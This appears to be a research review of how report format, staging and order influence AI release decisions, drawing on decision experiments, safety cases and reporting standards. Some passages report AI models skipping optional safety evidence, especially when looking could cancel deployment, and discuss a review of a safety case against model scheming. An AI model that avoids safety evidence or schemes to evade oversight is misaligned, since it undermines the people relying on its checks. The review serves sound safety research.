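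People often misjudge the probability of a chain of events even when they know the probability of each stage. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles. One bet required drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting it back each time, which has a 0.9⁷, or about 48%, chance. Most people preferred this bet to a single draw with a 50% chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet had a 52% chance.

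A common explanation is that people start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust it enough. They then overestimate the chance that every step happens and underestimate the chance that at least one of several things happens. Someone who read 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 without multiplying them might guess that the end-to-end risk was 0.01. If release were worth 0.006L, that person would hold the model, whereas someone who saw the correct figure of 0.001 and judged by expected loss would release it. At the same value of release, the weighting model predicted that the person who saw the three separate probabilities would release the model and the person who saw 0.001 would hold it.

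Unpacking and misjudged chains change what people think the probability is, so stating the correct total should remove much of the error. Reviewers may also have to judge whether the stages are dependent, which makes the total even harder to estimate from its parts. Weighting is a separate problem because it can change what people do with a probability they already know.

### Judging each part by itself

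Narrow bracketing means making a set of related decisions one at a time without considering their combined effect. For their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices and told them to look at both before deciding. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

The most popular pair was the certain gain with the risky loss, which 73% chose. Only 3% chose the risky gain with the certain loss. But the results of each pair are easy to compare once someone adds them up:

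| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certain gain and risky loss (chosen by 73%) | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and certain loss (chosen by 3%) | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The unpopular pair is $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers showed another 86 people the combined results, all of them chose it.

AI developers bracket narrowly when they accept risks one by one. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks tend to focus on whether each individual risk is acceptable, and often omit or only imply how to combine them. Suppose there are four routes to harm, and a company accepts any route with a probability below 0.002. If each has a probability of 0.0015, all four pass, but the probability that at least one leads to harm could be as high as 0.006. Reviewers could follow the rule without ever deciding whether that combined risk is acceptable.

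This problem doesn't depend on psychology, since a computer that applied the same limit to each route would make the same decisions. Psychology does matter if the company has an overall limit but its reviewers forget it while examining one route.

### Experiments on two-stage gambles

Kahneman and Tversky's experiment compared groups of people, so it could not show how many individuals would treat a staged gamble as equal to the combined one. Halevy tested this by asking 142 people to price bets on the colour of a ball. Each bet used one of four urns holding ten balls:

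- Urn 1 had five red balls and five black.
- Urn 2 had an unknown mixture of red and black.
- For urn 3, a random draw set the number of red balls, with every number from 0 to 10 equally likely.
- For urn 4, a random draw decided whether all ten balls were red or all ten were black.

A bet on either colour has a 50% chance of winning with urns 1, 3 and 4, although urns 3 and 4 add an earlier stage. Anyone who reduces the stages to one overall probability should ask the same price for all three, but only 23 of the 142 people did. In the version with a $20 prize, the average price was $8.37 for urn 1, $7.25 for urn 3 and $7.74 for urn 4. The bet with the unknown mixture had the lowest average, $6.66.

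The people who did not reduce did not all behave the same way. After allowing for some noise in the prices, Halevy classified 58 of them as treating urns 1 and 4 alike but urn 3 differently. Another 58 had prices that went steadily up or down as more of the uncertainty moved to the first stage. Averaging over both groups would hide these patterns.

Requiring three identical prices is a strict test, and a careless person could fail it without really preferring one urn to another. The typical gap was also small, and in the version with a $2 prize, the median difference between urns 1 and 4 was zero. So 23 in 142 is good evidence that exact reduction is rare, but not that most people would reverse an important decision when someone splits the risk into stages.

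Halevy also found that 22 of the 23 people who reduced were neutral about ambiguity, meaning they asked the same price for the unknown mixture as for the known one. Only six of the 119 who did not reduce were neutral. He concluded that any theory of how people respond to unknown probabilities should also explain why they fail to reduce known ones.

*Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) found a much weaker link between reducing compound risks and being neutral about ambiguity. In its version with 115 students, 17 reduced consistently, about the same share as in Halevy's experiment. Of the 30 students who were neutral about ambiguity, 17 failed to reduce. Four of the 17 who did reduce were not neutral, all of them engineers. If this is right, many reviewers would still treat a staged risk differently from the same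 risk in a single stage, even if a company removed every doubt about the stage probabilities.

Mathematical training made little difference. Among advanced students at an elite French engineering school, 14.7% reduced, compared with 15% of the other students. Technical reviewers may therefore be affected too. Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981 that university faculty and physicians also reversed their choices between equivalent descriptions of a problem, although that problem involved lives saved or lost, not stages.

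In a separate study with 94 students, Abdellaoui and colleagues also varied the chance of winning €50. The table shows how much less the students valued a split bet than a single-stage bet with the same chance. A negative figure means they valued the split bet more.

| Chance of winning | Average for all students | Comparing only the type of bet each student saw first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | €0.36 | −€0.92 |
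| 1 in 2 | €1.20 | €3.34 |
| 11 in 12 | €2.23 | €8.33 |

The second column of amounts may be more relevant to reviewers, who usually see a risk in only one form, but it compares different groups of students. People disliked splitting more when they were more likely to win. A release with a small risk has a high chance of turning out well, so by analogy a staged report could make reviewers more cautious, whereas the weighting model predicted less caution. The analogy is weak because the students could only win money or nothing, and their choices could not hurt anyone else.

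### How easily people can do the sums

However, *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) found that most participants, who included policymakers as well as students, did reduce known probabilities when these were simple enough. This suggests that some of the failures in other experiments come from difficulty with the arithmetic. Three round numbers on one page are fairly simple, but a release report has intervals, several routes and different groups of attackers, which make the arithmetic harder.

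Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, tested whether the payment method affects the result. Many experiments ask people to make a long series of choices and then pay for one picked at random, which turns the whole experiment into a staged gamble. Harrison and colleagues found violations of reduction under that method, but none when each person made a single choice for real money.

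This could explain some of the behaviour that Abdellaoui and colleagues found, because they paid for one randomly chosen task. It can't explain Halevy's results so easily, since he paid out on every bet. But Halevy acknowledges that when people do not reduce, the prices his method elicits may differ from what the bets are worth to them.

Release reviewers make one important decision at a time, so the result for single choices is encouraging. But their probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 are estimates, each subject to doubts about the test behind it. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* found that attitudes to ambiguity and to staged uncertainty were much more closely linked when the second layer of uncertainty was a matter of judgement. Its finding that most people combine known probabilities across stages into a single probability may therefore not apply to a safety report.

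### Is it a mistake to treat the two reports differently?

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Hammond (1988) argues for consistency on the grounds that choices should depend only on their consequences. Before Kahneman and Tversky's game starts, someone might prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, and so plan to take the 80% chance of 4,000 at the second stage. If they reach that stage and then prefer the certain 3,000, they will want to abandon the plan. They might even pay beforehand to be held to the plan, and pay again later to escape from it.

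Hammond rules this out by requiring people to choose the same way at a later point in a decision as they would if the decision had started there. This requirement and the principle that only consequences matter together lead to the independence condition, which is central to expected utility theory. Under this condition, adding the same extra possibility to two options should not change which one a person prefers.

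But a person can avoid broken plans without accepting reduction. *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal, 1990) examines people who work backwards from the last stage, replacing each stage with the certain amount they consider equally good or bad. Someone who did this with the weighting function above would treat the monitoring stage as a certain loss of 0.111L. A 0.1 chance of that loss would then count as a certain loss of 0.170 × 0.111L, or about 0.019L. At the start, this becomes 0.257 × 0.019L, or 0.0049L, which matches the staged weight in the table.

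This person knows in advance what they will do at each stage and sticks to it. They give up Hammond's principle that the path to a result cannot matter when the final results and their probabilities are the same. The dispute is therefore more about whether people may reasonably care how uncertainty unfolds than about whether they can follow a plan.

*Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) studies people who prefer to learn everything at once. For them, splitting a gamble into stages can make it less attractive but never more. Dillenberger calls what they would give up to avoid the gradual version the "gradual resolution premium". Abdellaoui and colleagues measured the same quantity in their €50 bets and call it the "compound risk premium". This preference can be sensible, because a person who finds each round of news stressful may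 have good reason to give something up for a single answer.

Letting the stages change the decision is much harder to defend in a release review. The people who might be harmed don't attend the review meetings, and their risk is one in a thousand whether the evidence is staged or combined. Only the reviewers feel any stress from the staging, and they shouldn't expose the public to more risk to avoid it, or deny people a useful model because three meetings felt worse than one. If a staged report leads to release and a combined report leads to a hold, whoever lays out the report can also influence the decision. So Hammond's argument seems stronger for an organisation deciding about risks to other people than for someone gambling with their own money.

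Experiments give some support to both sides. Everyone who saw the combined results in the 1981 bracketing problem chose the better pair, which suggests that the earlier choices were a mistake people would want to correct. But Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a later study by Halevy in which 20–30% of participants were still not neutral about ambiguity after he had taught them to reduce compound lotteries, so some people seem to keep part of their attitude to uncertainty even when they understand the arithmetic.

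### When a stage gives a real chance to stop

Reduction applies only when the stages produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities as the single gamble. If reviewers can learn something at a gate and stop, they can change those probabilities. Expected utility theory then gives a good reason to prefer a staged review.

Suppose nobody knows how well monitoring will work after release. There is a 0.8 chance that it will miss 5% of the attempts that reach it, making the end-to-end risk 0.001, and a 0.2 chance that it will miss 50%, making the risk 0.01. Release is worth 0.006L. If the company releases at once, the expected loss is (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01)L = 0.0028L, so the expected net benefit is 0.0032L.

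If a safe pilot first reveals how good the monitoring is, the company can limit release to the favourable case. The net benefit is then 0.8 × (0.006 − 0.001)L = 0.004L, so the pilot is worth up to 0.0008L. If delay or harm during the pilot would cause a greater loss than that, the company should not run it. If the company would release whatever the pilot revealed, the pilot has no value for this decision.

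*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example that starts with whether a company called RobotCorp should deploy a system. The question then changes to whether to invest more in safety controls and evidence, which is decided at an internal gate, and deployment is left to a later gate. The head of product development makes the internal decision, and the stated purpose is to accelerate development.

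A manager could reasonably approve the investment and later refuse deployment on the same estimate of risk. Investing requires only enough confidence that the company will be able to control the risk and that the benefits will outweigh the costs. The example also describes halting the safety work as reversible, which would not be true of every decision to deploy. The paper suggests that people often reframe decisions like this in practice. If so, some apparent effects of staging may come from asking reviewers a different question at each gate.

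### Research on AI release decisions

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI release reviewers judge the same safety results differently in a staged report than in a combined one. The closest theoretical work concerns how several people with different requirements can agree on a release. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) treats release requirements as gates, so one failed critical check is enough to block deployment. Each person scores the options in their own way and has a minimum score they will accept.

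In the paper, the developer can also choose a lottery, which is a random mixture of options. For instance, a company might send 90% of its traffic to a model that performs well but is risky, and 10% to a more robust fallback. The mixture may meet everyone's limits even though neither model would alone. The developer then has to find an acceptable mixture by asking the people involved about possible ones.

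Whether a reviewer reduces a mixture of models to its average risk can change the release decision. Suppose the limit on risk is 0.002, and nine users in ten get a strong model with a risk of 0.0022 while the rest get a fallback with a risk of 0.0002. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.0022 + 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.002, which equals the limit, so a reviewer who uses the average would accept the mixture. A reviewer who judges each model separately would block it because the strong model is above the limit.

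The second reviewer may not be wrong. The average is the right figure if the limit is meant to cap total harm, but it hides a failure if the limit is meant to guarantee every user a minimum level of safety. Two reviewers could understand the mathematics equally well and still disagree, because the company has not said what its limit is for.

An experiment on real reviewers would have to separate these possibilities. It could randomly assign reviewers to three groups and give them all the same estimates, pass rule and options. The first group would read a single report, the second would read the results stage by stage, and the third would read the staged report with the end-to-end risk already calculated. If the third group decided like the first, any difference between the first two groups would probably come from the arithmetic. If the third group still differed from the first, the researchers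 would have better reason to suspect that the cause was how people weigh risks or read a sequence of results.

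## How report format, order and content affect reviewers

A few experiments resemble a release review more closely than bets on coloured balls do. In some, people read about AI systems and had to choose or recommend one. In others, AI models acted as the reviewers. None involved people deciding whether to release a frontier model.

A new report format can change how confident reviewers are, what they decide, or how often they decide correctly, and it can change one of these without the others. A switch from release to hold, for example, is an improvement only if the model is above the risk limit. Researchers can measure how often reviewers decide correctly only in cases with a known right answer, and few of these studies included such cases.

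### Choosing between models with a more detailed report

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built *RiskRAG*, a tool that drafts risk reports for AI models from records of past incidents and from model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their models. Only 14% of the 450,000 model cards the team examined mentioned any risks. A RiskRAG report links each risk to particular uses, ranks the risks and suggests remedies.

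In the main experiment, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals read short descriptions of two models and chose one for a media task, such as transcribing speech for broadcast subtitles. They then read about a real incident involving a similar task, along with risk reports on both models, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice with different pairs of models, once with RiskRAG reports and once with the risk sections of the original model cards.

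| | Developers | Designers | Media professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their choice, RiskRAG v original card | 82% v 76% | 70% v 62% | No more often with RiskRAG |
| Confidence fell after reading | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |
| Fell further with RiskRAG | Not significantly | Not significantly | Not significantly |
| Better explanations with RiskRAG | Yes | Yes | Not significantly |
| Preferred RiskRAG | 58% | 63% | 70% |

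Most developers and designers changed their minds whichever report they read. The number who did so differed between the two reports by about two developers and three designers, which could easily be chance. The incident may have caused many of the changes, because every participant read it alongside their report.

Rao and colleagues link the fall in confidence to more cautious reasoning among people who read the RiskRAG reports. The qualitative comments give this some support, but the statistical test does not. Confidence fell after people read about risks, but neither the size of the fall nor the time people took to decide differed significantly between the two reports.

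The best evidence for RiskRAG is in the explanations people wrote for their choices. Three of the researchers counted the risks and remedies in each explanation and rated how well it weighed risks against benefits. Developers and designers scored higher with RiskRAG. But part of this score rewards people for repeating what they just read, and a RiskRAG report gives them more risks and remedies to repeat. The researchers paired models of similar quality so that neither was the right choice, which means the experiment can't show that anyone chose better.

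Preference is a poor substitute for that missing measure. Media professionals liked RiskRAG most, but they were the only group whose explanations did not significantly improve. In an earlier test with 50 developers, 74% preferred RiskRAG to a model card. They rated it higher for its coverage of risks and its remedies, but not significantly higher for being easy to understand or relevant to the task.

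The participants also had to pick one of the two models, whereas release reviewers can refuse to release a model. So the study is better evidence that a detailed report helps people write about risks than that it would make a review panel more likely to hold back a dangerous model.

A shorter format can help too. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) asked 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Some worked from a full impact assessment report and others from a card that summarised the risks and benefits in plain terms. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This task is closer to a gate decision because participants could argue against the system. But the study measured the quality of the emails, and a well-argued email can still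 recommend the wrong decision.

A report's length and colours may affect how reviewers judge an AI model. Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts found short cards about AI models easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less when the card was short. They also cite research showing that people perceive more risk when a warning is red. A company could therefore make reviewers more or less worried by changing the colour of a chart, without changing the evidence.

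### When the researchers know the right answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who checked answers from AI models. Some of the answers were wrong, so the researchers could compare confidence with accuracy. In one of their studies, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were incorrect. If a release panel feels surer after a second round of reading, it may have learned something or may only have found more material that agreed with the first report.

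In another of their studies, people saw arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the tested methods had no overall advantage. In a release review, this format could reduce false releases. But if it also lowered accuracy when the AI was right, it could cause more false holds.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from earlier work with more optimistic findings about simple methods of this kind. They concluded that the human checkers probably did well partly because they knew things the AI did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve, so a format that worked with an older model may need testing again.

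### Judging the parts and the whole

When people judge the parts of a problem and then the whole, the answers often conflict. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested this with 96 people in a Spanish laboratory in April 2019. The participants forecast whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition. Their pay depended partly on their accuracy.

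For each question, they gave four answers:

1. How likely is the person to act?
2. How high would the chance of success have to be before the person acted?
3. What is the actual chance of success?
4. How likely is the person to act, now that you have thought about it?

Someone who thinks May needs a 60% chance of winning to call an election, and that she has an 80% chance, should expect her to call it. The researchers counted a forecast as inconsistent if the first answer was on the wrong side of 50%, given the second and third.

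Nearly 64% of participants were inconsistent at least once. This figure makes inconsistency look more common than it was, because everyone had three chances to be inconsistent and about 70% of the individual forecasts were consistent. If each forecast independently had a 30% chance of being inconsistent, about 66% of people would have at least one inconsistency. Some of these participants may also have reasonably believed that May would act against her own interests, which the test counts as an error.

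Most people kept their original forecast when asked again. Revision made 12.8% of the inconsistent forecasts consistent, but it also made 3.5% of the consistent ones inconsistent. The forecasts that people changed became somewhat more accurate on average. Since people chose whether to revise, this does not show that requiring everyone to revise would help.

Gomez and colleagues then used four rules to calculate new forecasts from the second and third answers. One rule predicted with certainty that the person would act if the chance of success was above the required level and would not act if it was below. This made the forecasts consistent but less accurate. The other three rules gave less extreme probabilities, and their forecasts were more accurate than people's direct forecasts.

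Some of that improvement may come from avoiding extreme forecasts. One of the three successful rules only gives probabilities between 27% and 73%, which limits the penalty for being wrong. The calculated forecasts helped the worst forecasters and tended to hurt the best ones, and about half of them scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have.

A release reviewer who knows each stage of the running example but misjudges its total risk has the same kind of conflict, and a formula could remove it. The findings apply to release reviewers only to a limited extent, because the participants were guessing what a famous person would do and had no test results to read.

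### Reading a full safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a document much more like those used in release decisions. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of them.

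The reviewers first read the case on their own and noted concerns. They then did a structured review, in which they checked the case's scope and logic, listed routes to harm, and built arguments for the opposite conclusion. They found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant use by its own staff or across all of Google.

They also found counterexamples to the claim about stealth. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody had to hide the update, because it had already passed through ordinary controls. A model with similar access might therefore cause great harm without exceptional stealth. If so, DeepMind's test results could all be correct without supporting its conclusion.

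This case study shows that careful readers can find important gaps in a published safety case, but it does not show how much the structure helped, because the same people did both readings, they spent far longer on the second, and there was no comparison group. One structured exercise, a formal weighing of the evidence, was useful to the people who did it but produced nothing directly usable. We also don't know whether the review would have changed DeepMind's decision to release Gemini, because it is unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to make that decision.

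*LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites guidance warning that reviewers of assurance cases, which include safety cases, may focus on presentation when a document runs to hundreds of pages. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) predicts that developers who assess their own cases will favour evidence that their systems are safe, for example by choosing test tasks that are less likely to reveal a dangerous capability. Both concerns are plausible, but neither paper measured how often these problems occur in AI release reviews.

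### AI judges and the order of cases

Human reviewers often disagree with each other. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. AI judges can also give different answers for reasons unrelated to the case they are judging.

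Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave the same 30 research proposals to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each judge received all 30 together and accepted or rejected them one by one. Each did this for 200 random orders of the proposals, making 6,000 decisions in total.

Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). Some of this gap would appear even if one decision had no influence on the next, because a judge that has just accepted a strong proposal has one fewer strong proposal left among the other 29. This effect alone could produce a gap of up to 3.4 points.

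Li and Ding dealt with this by fitting a statistical model that accounts for each proposal's quality. In that model, an acceptance still made the next one less likely for all three judges. Claude's decisions also depended on each of the previous three decisions and on whether the proposal came first in the batch. The order therefore changed decisions, but Li and Ding had no independent record of which proposals deserved acceptance, so they couldn't tell which orders led to better decisions.

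Averaging over random orders is enough to find the best proposal under fairly mild conditions. But it can still give a biased comparison between two groups of proposals, no matter how many orders the judge sees.

These effects matter most when one AI judge grades many answers in a single batch during a safety evaluation, whereas a release committee usually decides on one model at a time. Having just approved the previous stage might also influence the committee's members, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would, or in which direction.

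### Which files the judge sees

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for grading how well developers have engineered a released AI agent. Three AI judges rated each agent on 40 points, such as whether it could run without limit and whether it protected secrets. Fixed rules then turned the ratings into a grade from zero to seven stripes. The judges could not read all the code, so software assembled a dossier of up to 90,000 characters. They typically saw 11 files from a folder of more than 130.

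The researchers changed the order in which the software selected files, putting files whose names suggested a safeguard before those that ran the agent's main loop. Because the size limit stayed the same, this also changed which files fitted into the dossier. The dossiers changed for nine of the 30 agents, and new judges rated each of those nine on six safety points.

Of these 54 ratings, 23 changed. Three went up, nine went down, and 11 changed because the judges became able or unable to assess something. When a different panel read the same dossier, only six of the 54 changed. The selection of files therefore affected the ratings much more than the choice of panel did.

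No final grade changed, partly because the grading rules allowed little change. Nobody ran the agents, and without evidence from actual runs an agent could get at most two stripes. One weak safety rating kept it at one stripe, so a second made no difference.

In another comparison, the panel changed and, for most agents, so did the dossier. Only 11 of 22 grades stayed the same, which is no better than chance, compared with 27 of 30 when only the panel changed. In the original assessment, 12 agents had no definite grade because the judges had not seen material they needed, although the released files contained it.

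All the judges were models from one family, and the researchers revised their rules after seeing earlier results. They did not compare the ratings with human judgments or with harm in use. The study is good evidence that an assessment can depend on who selects the files, but it doesn't show which selection gives the right grade.

### Whether the reviewer asks for the report

Even a clear safety report can't affect a reviewer who doesn't open it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether AI models would look at optional safety evidence before deploying a system in areas such as healthcare or cybersecurity. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and halting earned none.

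There were 900 scenarios, which varied the subject area and four other conditions:

- The chance that the evidence would reveal a problem was 10%, 40% or 70%.
- The problem could be negligible, low, medium or high in severity.
- Looking cost 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or else could trigger a mandatory review and cancellation of the project.
- The model could open a named report, search for a report that might exist, or look through general background records.

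The table shows how often each model looked at the evidence. The last column comes from a separate set of 50 scenarios. In that set, every model looked every time if the evidence was free and carried no further duties.

| Model | Overall | Negligible severity | High severity | Cost of 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | Nearly always | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 32% |
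| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | Nearly always | 33% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 18% |

The models responded strongly to severity and cost but weakly to probability. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by 13 to 21 percentage points for three of the models, while Opus inspected nearly every time regardless. This is odd because almost all their explanations compared expected gains and losses, which depend on probability.

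Suppose every problem would cause a failure and the evidence would reveal it. If p is the probability of a problem, deploying without checking the evidence scores 100(1 − p) − 150p points on average. Checking first and halting if there is a problem scores 100(1 − p) minus the points deducted for checking, so the evidence is worth 150p points before the deduction. At a 10% probability, that is 15 points, which justifies a deduction of 10 but not 30 or 60. At 70%, it is 105 points, which justifies every deduction in the test. The actual value also depends on severity, since a negligible problem might not cause a failure, but a model that reasoned this way should respond to probability more than these models did.

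Overall, the way the scenario described the evidence rarely changed the model's behaviour, which stayed the same in 74–97% of matched scenarios. But Tafveez also selected borderline cases in which a model had declined to look, and replaced the general records with a report that it could search for. The models then looked in 48–80% of these cases, and often did not mention the change in their explanations. Some other wording had to change too, so the mention of a report may not be the only cause.

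Once they had seen a serious problem, the models usually made the decision that the test defined as correct. Opus and Sonnet halted every time they should have, GPT-5.5 in 93.8% of those cases, and o3 in 88.0%. Opus had the lowest overall halt rate, at 53.0%, but it also inspected far more of the harmless cases than the others did, and in those it was right not to halt.

The threat of cancellation had mixed effects. In the set of 50 scenarios, o3 looked at free evidence 86% of the time without that threat, but only 40% of the time when finding a problem would oblige it to act and could delay or cancel the project. But in the main test, a warning that asking for the report could lead to cancellation made the models more likely to look, perhaps because it made the report seem like a required step. People on a release team could face the same pressure if asking for more evidence might lead to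 the launch being cancelled, but Tafveez tested only AI models, in short written scenarios stating that the evidence was available.

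## Writing the report for a release decision

Staff write a release report for the few people who will decide what happens to a system. Most published advice is about model reports, or system cards, which developers write for outsiders, but much of it also applies to release reports.

The report should give reviewers the essentials on one page, followed by the full results. The table lists the essentials in reading order, with the kind of support each one has.

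| Item | Why reviewers need it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The exact decision and the release conditions | The same risk might justify a small pilot but not a general launch | Argument |
| The pass rule and the date staff fixed it | Reviewers can see whether anyone moved the limit after the results came in | Analogy with preregistration in social science |
| End-to-end risk and its uncertainty | People often misjudge the total when they see only the stages | Experiments on bets, mostly with students |
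| Each stage's conditional result | Reviewers can check the total and find its weakest part | Argument from the chain rule |
| Results before and after safeguards | Reviewers can see how much depends on the safeguards | Argument, with a small case study |
| Tests not run | People hardly notice what is missing from a list of causes | Experiment on why cars fail to start |
| Changes since testing | Results can go out of date without anyone noticing | Analogy with machine-learning pipelines |
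| The strongest evidence against release | It may help reviewers catch a wrong recommendation | Experiments on checking AI answers, with mixed results |
| What would change the recommendation | Reviewers can tell whether any result could have led to a different conclusion | Analogy with falsifiable predictions in science |

The report should name the exact version that staff tested, because the company may want to release a different one. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, had two pre-release versions and stated which one it used for its question-and-answer tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, but that nobody evaluated the model for chemical risk. A reviewer needs both facts and could not learn the second from biology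 results alone.

Staff should also mark which figures are estimates so that readers don't mistake them for measurements. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does this in a comparison of AI models in which 13 of the 70 basic values are estimates.

The EU already expects several of these items. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer explains why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still give its reasons for proceeding on time. Regulators may therefore read the justification before they can check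 all the evidence for it. The code is voluntary, but the Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### STREAM: a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They revised the list after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover which threat the test is relevant to, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, the results, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and how the developer interpreted the findings.

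Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth a whole point. For example, a developer meets the minimum on uncertainty by giving a confidence interval or something similar, and gets full credit by also stating how many times it ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full credit on every criterion.

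The criteria on interpretation are the most useful for a release decision. To meet them, the developer states its conclusion about the risk, how that conclusion affected its actions, and what evidence would have changed its mind. For full credit, it also says whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible outsider. It reports how long the safety team had to consider the results before launch, because some teams have had only hours or days. It also describes any notable disagreements or states that there were none.

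Another criterion requires a developer either to report results under other important conditions, such as with different safeguards or tools, or to state explicitly that it did no such testing.

Some details could help an attacker, and STREAM allows a developer to leave these out if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends publishing high-level findings in general, but warns that one confirming a specific new biological threat may be too sensitive to publish. Neither exception is a good reason to keep such details from the people who decide on the release.

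STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for describing a badly flawed test. It also covers only benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, these made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI also found that developers gave too little information about other kinds of evaluation for readers to interpret the results.

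In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who also co-wrote STREAM, compared the standard with three model reports from spring 2025. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were among the most detailed available, and the companies had written them before STREAM existed. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven. In particular, no developer said concretely what results would have led it to a different conclusion.

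Individual tests scored lower than these combined figures. The best-documented test in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Much of the missing information, such as the number of questions or the scores of human experts, would have been easy to supply.

Small details of a test, such as its answer format, can change what a result means. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which models must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but OpenAI could have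 warned that the easier format might hide an improvement.

Three reports from one season are weak evidence of current practice. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which looks at what companies disclose about outside audits, cites analyses that found a decline in reporting quality.

### Results before and after safeguards

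Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that testing a model only with its safeguards, or only without them, can give misleading results. Suppose a model with safeguards gives useful help in 20 of 1,000 misuse attempts. Without safeguards, it might have helped in 200, which would mean the safeguards stop nine in ten of those, or in only 20, which would mean they stop none. If thieves stole the weights and removed the safeguards, the model would help in 200 attempts in the first case and 20 in the second.

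Bowen and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety research group FAR.AI, use the two sets of results to suggest a release decision:

- If a model has no dangerous capabilities and refuses harmful requests reliably, the company can probably release it widely, even with open weights.
- If it has no dangerous capabilities but refuses poorly, release may still be safe, although the company should fix the safeguards before it builds a more capable model.
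- If it is dangerous but refuses reliably, the company may be able to offer restricted access through its own servers, provided that it protects the weights.
- If it is dangerous and also complies with harmful requests, the company should strengthen the safeguards before any release.

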